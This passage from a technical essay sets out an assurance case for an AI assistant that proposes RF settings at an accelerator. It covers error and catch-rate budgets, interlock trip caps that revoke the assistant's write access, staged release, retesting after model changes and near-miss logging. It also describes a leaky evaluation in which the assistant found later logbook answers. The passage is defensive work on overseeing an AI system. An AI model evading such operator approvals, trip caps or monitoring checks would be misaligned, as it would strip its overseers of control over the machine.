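| 2. A wrong setting within those limits cannot injure anyone or damage equipment | Interlocks, and a cap on the trips the assistant may cause | Safety analysis, interlock tests, a count of trips | A slow effect causes a trip that nobody links to the change |
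| 3. At most 4% of proposals are wrong | The model, its documents and its tools | Past and simulated faults with confirmed causes | The test set contains too few rare faults |
| 4. Operators stop at least 80% of wrong proposals | Operators and the approval screen | Deliberately wrong proposals in the queue | Operators check less carefully on busy shifts |
| 5. The system in service is the one the laboratory tested | Version control, repeated checks and any outside vendor | Version records, a fixed set of test questions | A vendor changes the model but keeps its name |

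Suppose the assistant makes 500 proposals a year, of which 20 (4%) are wrong, and operators stop 16 of those. If one in four of the remaining wrong changes loses the beam, the assistant causes one beam loss a year, which is within the limit. If operators stop only half of the wrong proposals, it causes 2.5 a year. The beam-time part of the top claim therefore depends on the model's error rate, the share of errors operators stop, and the one-in-four estimate, which needs evidence from a simulation.

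The damage part of the assurance case should hold even if the model is useless and the operators approve everything. The limits and interlocks provide most of this protection, but a bad model could still trip the interlocks so often that a failure becomes more likely. If an interlock trips within ten minutes of a change the assistant proposed, the tool layer therefore removes the assistant's write access until somebody has reviewed the trip. After the third such trip in a year, the assistant stays read-only. The safety analysis can then allow for three extra demands on the interlocks a year, whatever the model does.

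One defeater for the ten-minute window is that a change in cavity voltage might warm a component slowly and cause a trip an hour later, which the software would not count. Engineers can lengthen the window to four hours if the slowest part of the cavity settles within that time. Some unrelated trips will then count against the assistant, but this reduces availability, not safety. The record should also state the remaining risk, such as several small changes adding up over a week, and require a new review whenever somebody alters the cavity's cooling. Feakins, Habli and Morgan would have a named risk owner decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

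Suppose the strongest-looking evidence in the case is the developers' report that the assistant matched the logbook's diagnosis for 192 of 200 past RF faults, or 96%. During the test, the assistant could search the logbook, where an operator wrote "arc detector faulty, replaced" an hour after one of those faults. For such a fault, the test measured how well the assistant finds answers that somebody else had worked out. When the engineers repeat the test and hide everything written after each fault began, the score falls to 148, or 74%. They then notice that 60 of the 200 faults came from the same bad detector and that some of the causes in the logbook were unconfirmed guesses.

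Sub-claim 3 might still be true, because the assistant can decline to propose a setting when it is unsure, but the 96% no longer supports the sub-claim. The laboratory can run the repeat test only if it knows when each entry was written. This is one reason Du and colleagues want records to keep the time of an event separate from the time somebody recorded it.

### Release in six stages

The laboratory can't gather all this evidence before the assistant has any contact with the machine, but it can release the assistant in stages, with each stage supplying evidence for the next.

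| Stage | Entry test | Stop if | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past faults | Confirmed causes; later documents hidden | The assistant reports a reading it never took | Fix the fault, then test on unseen cases |
| Digital twin | At most 4% wrong proposals in replay | The twin and the real machine respond differently to a known change | Return to replay and correct the twin |
| Silent running beside operators | No out-of-range write gets through in the twin; the live connection is read-only | The assistant slows the archive or the control network | Disconnect it; operators lose nothing |
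| Read-only advice | Live diagnoses about as good as in replay; fewer false alarms than real faults | Somebody acts on a wrong diagnosis without the agreed check | Hide the advice; the alarm list and old procedures remain |
| Approved writes | Operators stop 80% of deliberately wrong proposals | A command differs from what the operator approved, or a third beam loss occurs in a year | Set the gateway to read-only; restore the recorded settings if the machine state allows |
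| Bounded unattended actions | 299 approved changes of one reversible kind in a row without an error | A reading leaves its expected range, or the model stops answering | Hold or restore the setting, as tested for that device; require approval again |

The early stages follow the advice of CISA and its partner agencies to test AI on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic non-production systems with real hardware, and only then in production. The agencies also recommend setting thresholds in advance for returning to a system without AI. The laboratory therefore has to keep its existing routines in working order so that it can return to them.

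A digital twin can be wrong in the same way as the assistant. DESY's *AI for Control Systems*, a field study and design proposal, describes a cut fibre-optic cable that caused a two-day outage because the backup line had the wrong capacity. DESY argues that simulation combined with up-to-date documentation would have caught this. But a twin built from the original drawings would have shown the backup working. Engineers should compare the twin with recent measurements before relying on it to test a proposal.

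RF faults are too rare for silent running to show that the diagnostic error rate is low. A ring with 60 faults a year has about 15 in three months, and 15 correct diagnoses in a row would rule out only error rates above 18%. But three months is about 2,200 hours, which is enough to estimate the false alarm rate. At one false alarm per 100 hours, there would be 22 false alarms and 15 real faults, so most alarms would be false.

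Silent running is also the last chance to compare the assistant with operators who have not seen its answers. Once operators can read its diagnosis, they may first inspect the part it names and record that part as the cause. The laboratory should therefore save the assistant's diagnosis and the operators' during this stage, and judge which was right only after the repair.

The last stage removes the operator's check, so sub-claim 4 no longer helps. Suppose the assistant may make 100 small tuner adjustments a year without approval, and 1% are wrong. On average, one wrong adjustment then reaches the machine each year, and by the same one-in-four estimate, these errors cause a beam loss about once every four years. That may be acceptable for a tuner. It does not justify letting the assistant adjust a bending magnet without approval, because each kind of action needs its own run of 299. Many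 laboratories will have good reason to stop at the stage where an operator approves each write.

### What makes the case lapse

The top claim names version 1.0, so a change to the assistant or the machine can leave the laboratory with a case for a system it no longer runs. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers reusable templates for AI systems, including patterns for model updates. For the RF assistant, the minimum would be:

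| Change | What may go wrong | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Any answer may change | Full replay, twin, the operators' catch rate, then a short silent run |
| Changed prompt | The model may choose other tools or stop declining | Full replay; the twin if the assistant can write |
| New tool | The model may use it for tasks that an old tool did well | The tool's own limits; replay of the old tasks |
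| Renamed channels | A once-correct name is dead or means something else | Every channel question, both permitted lists, saved panels and scripts |
| Machine upgrade | Old faults and limits no longer describe the plant | Safety analysis first, then limits, twin and new simulated faults |
| Stale or corrected document | The assistant cites a real source for an outdated value | Questions that use the document; notes and skills that rely on it |

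Sub-claims 1 and 2 still hold for a new model version, since neither depends on the model. This is the main practical benefit of basing the safety argument on the tool layer and the interlocks. The operators' catch rate must be measured again, because a model that produces more fluent text can make a wrong proposal harder to spot.

Stale documents are the easiest change to miss, because a document can become wrong without anyone editing it. In 79% of the interviews in DESY's study, interviewees confirmed problems with scattered knowledge, stale documentation or unmapped dependencies. DESY points out that automatic checks don't help if they use the same outdated source. Giving each document that the assistant may cite an owner and a review date would at least limit how long an error can last.

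The APS has the most developed rules for its agents' skills, or stored procedures. Du and colleagues treat skills as code, with version numbers and reviews, and require an extra level of review for any skill that changes the state of an instrument. They plan a central catalogue in which each entry points to one fixed version. Replacing that version will require an authenticated request and an administrator's approval. So far, the accelerator staff have begun a shared collection of skills that they first validated in operation.

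The lessons that agents save to shared memory need the same review and rollback. Each lesson's record should also include the supporting evidence and the conditions in which the lesson applies. If somebody corrects the source of a lesson, the system should flag for review every note and procedure that depends on it. Du and colleagues also warn that a logbook entry is not confirmed just because several agents repeat it. These rules are sound, but a new model may respond differently to the same skill, so important skills need retesting when the model changes.

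### A fixed local model or a hosted one

A laboratory that runs a model on its own computers decides when the weights change, and it can rerun an old request on the same weights when it investigates an error. But it has to maintain the hardware, and the best downloadable models are some months behind the best hosted ones. DESY evaluates open models on a research platform under institutional control, partly because some operators are not allowed to send plant data outside.

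A hosted model may diagnose better, but the vendor can change or withdraw it. CISA and its partners advise buyers to require notice if the vendor discovers that the AI can give improper advice, and to retain the ability to switch AI features off. A laboratory should also ask for a fixed version with a retirement date, so that it has time to test the replacement.

Contracts do not detect an unannounced change to the model, so the laboratory should run a fixed set of questions every week. If the set has 50 questions and an update raises the error rate from 2% to 10%, an alarm set at four or more errors will detect the change in 75% of weekly runs. If the model has not changed and errors are independent, the alarm will go off falsely about once a year. Comparing each answer with last week's would detect smaller changes, but harmless rewording must not count as a change.

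Du and colleagues have repeatedly swapped models at the APS without changing the instrument-control code. This makes a swap easy for the programmers, but the evidence for sub-claim 3 does not apply to the new model. Nor does it apply to a backup model that takes over when the main one is unreachable. Du and colleagues want the switch to a backup to be visible to the user or to require approval. For the RF assistant, the backup should also be read-only unless it has passed the same tests as the main model.

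Either arrangement is reasonable for read-only advice, and it is probably best to use the model that diagnoses problems better. When the model can write to the control system, a fixed version matters more than a few points of accuracy.

### Records and near misses

After an error, an investigator has to reconstruct what the assistant had in front of it. The log therefore needs:

- the model version, its settings and the full prompt
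- every passage it retrieved, with the document's revision
- every tool call, with its arguments, result and time
- the versions of the skills, channel lists and limits
- the proposal as the operator saw it, and the operator's decision
- readings from the machine afterwards

CISA and its partners want the AI to have its own identity in the logs. If it moves a magnet under an operator's account, the archive will show that the operator moved it. DESY proposes a log that software can add to but nobody can edit. Du and colleagues also distinguish between a check that found nothing and a check that could not run, because an error log may be empty only because the program that fills it has stopped.

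Suppose cavity 3 trips and the assistant proposes lowering the voltage of cavity 2. The operator refuses, and the beam is unaffected. Staff see in the log that the assistant used a wiring note from March, although engineers renumbered the cavities in June. They can correct the note, find earlier answers based on it and add the fault to the replay set. They can also enter the problem in the hazard log, the running list of hazards and the actions against them, and reopen the part of the assurance case that relies on the documents being current.

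Most of the information comes from such near misses. On the figures above, the assistant makes 20 wrong proposals a year, and one of them causes a beam loss. A laboratory that investigates only beam losses learns from one case instead of 20. The review should also cover commands that the tool layer blocked and settings that an operator soon reversed. Operators will report their own mistaken approvals only if nobody punishes them for it.

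Once staff have corrected the assistant for a near miss, they can use that case only to check whether the correction still works. To estimate the error rate, they need other faults that the developers have not used. If near misses fall from 16 refusals a year to 4, the assistant may have improved or the operators may have stopped checking its proposals. Staff can distinguish between these by seeing whether operators still catch the deliberately wrong proposals.
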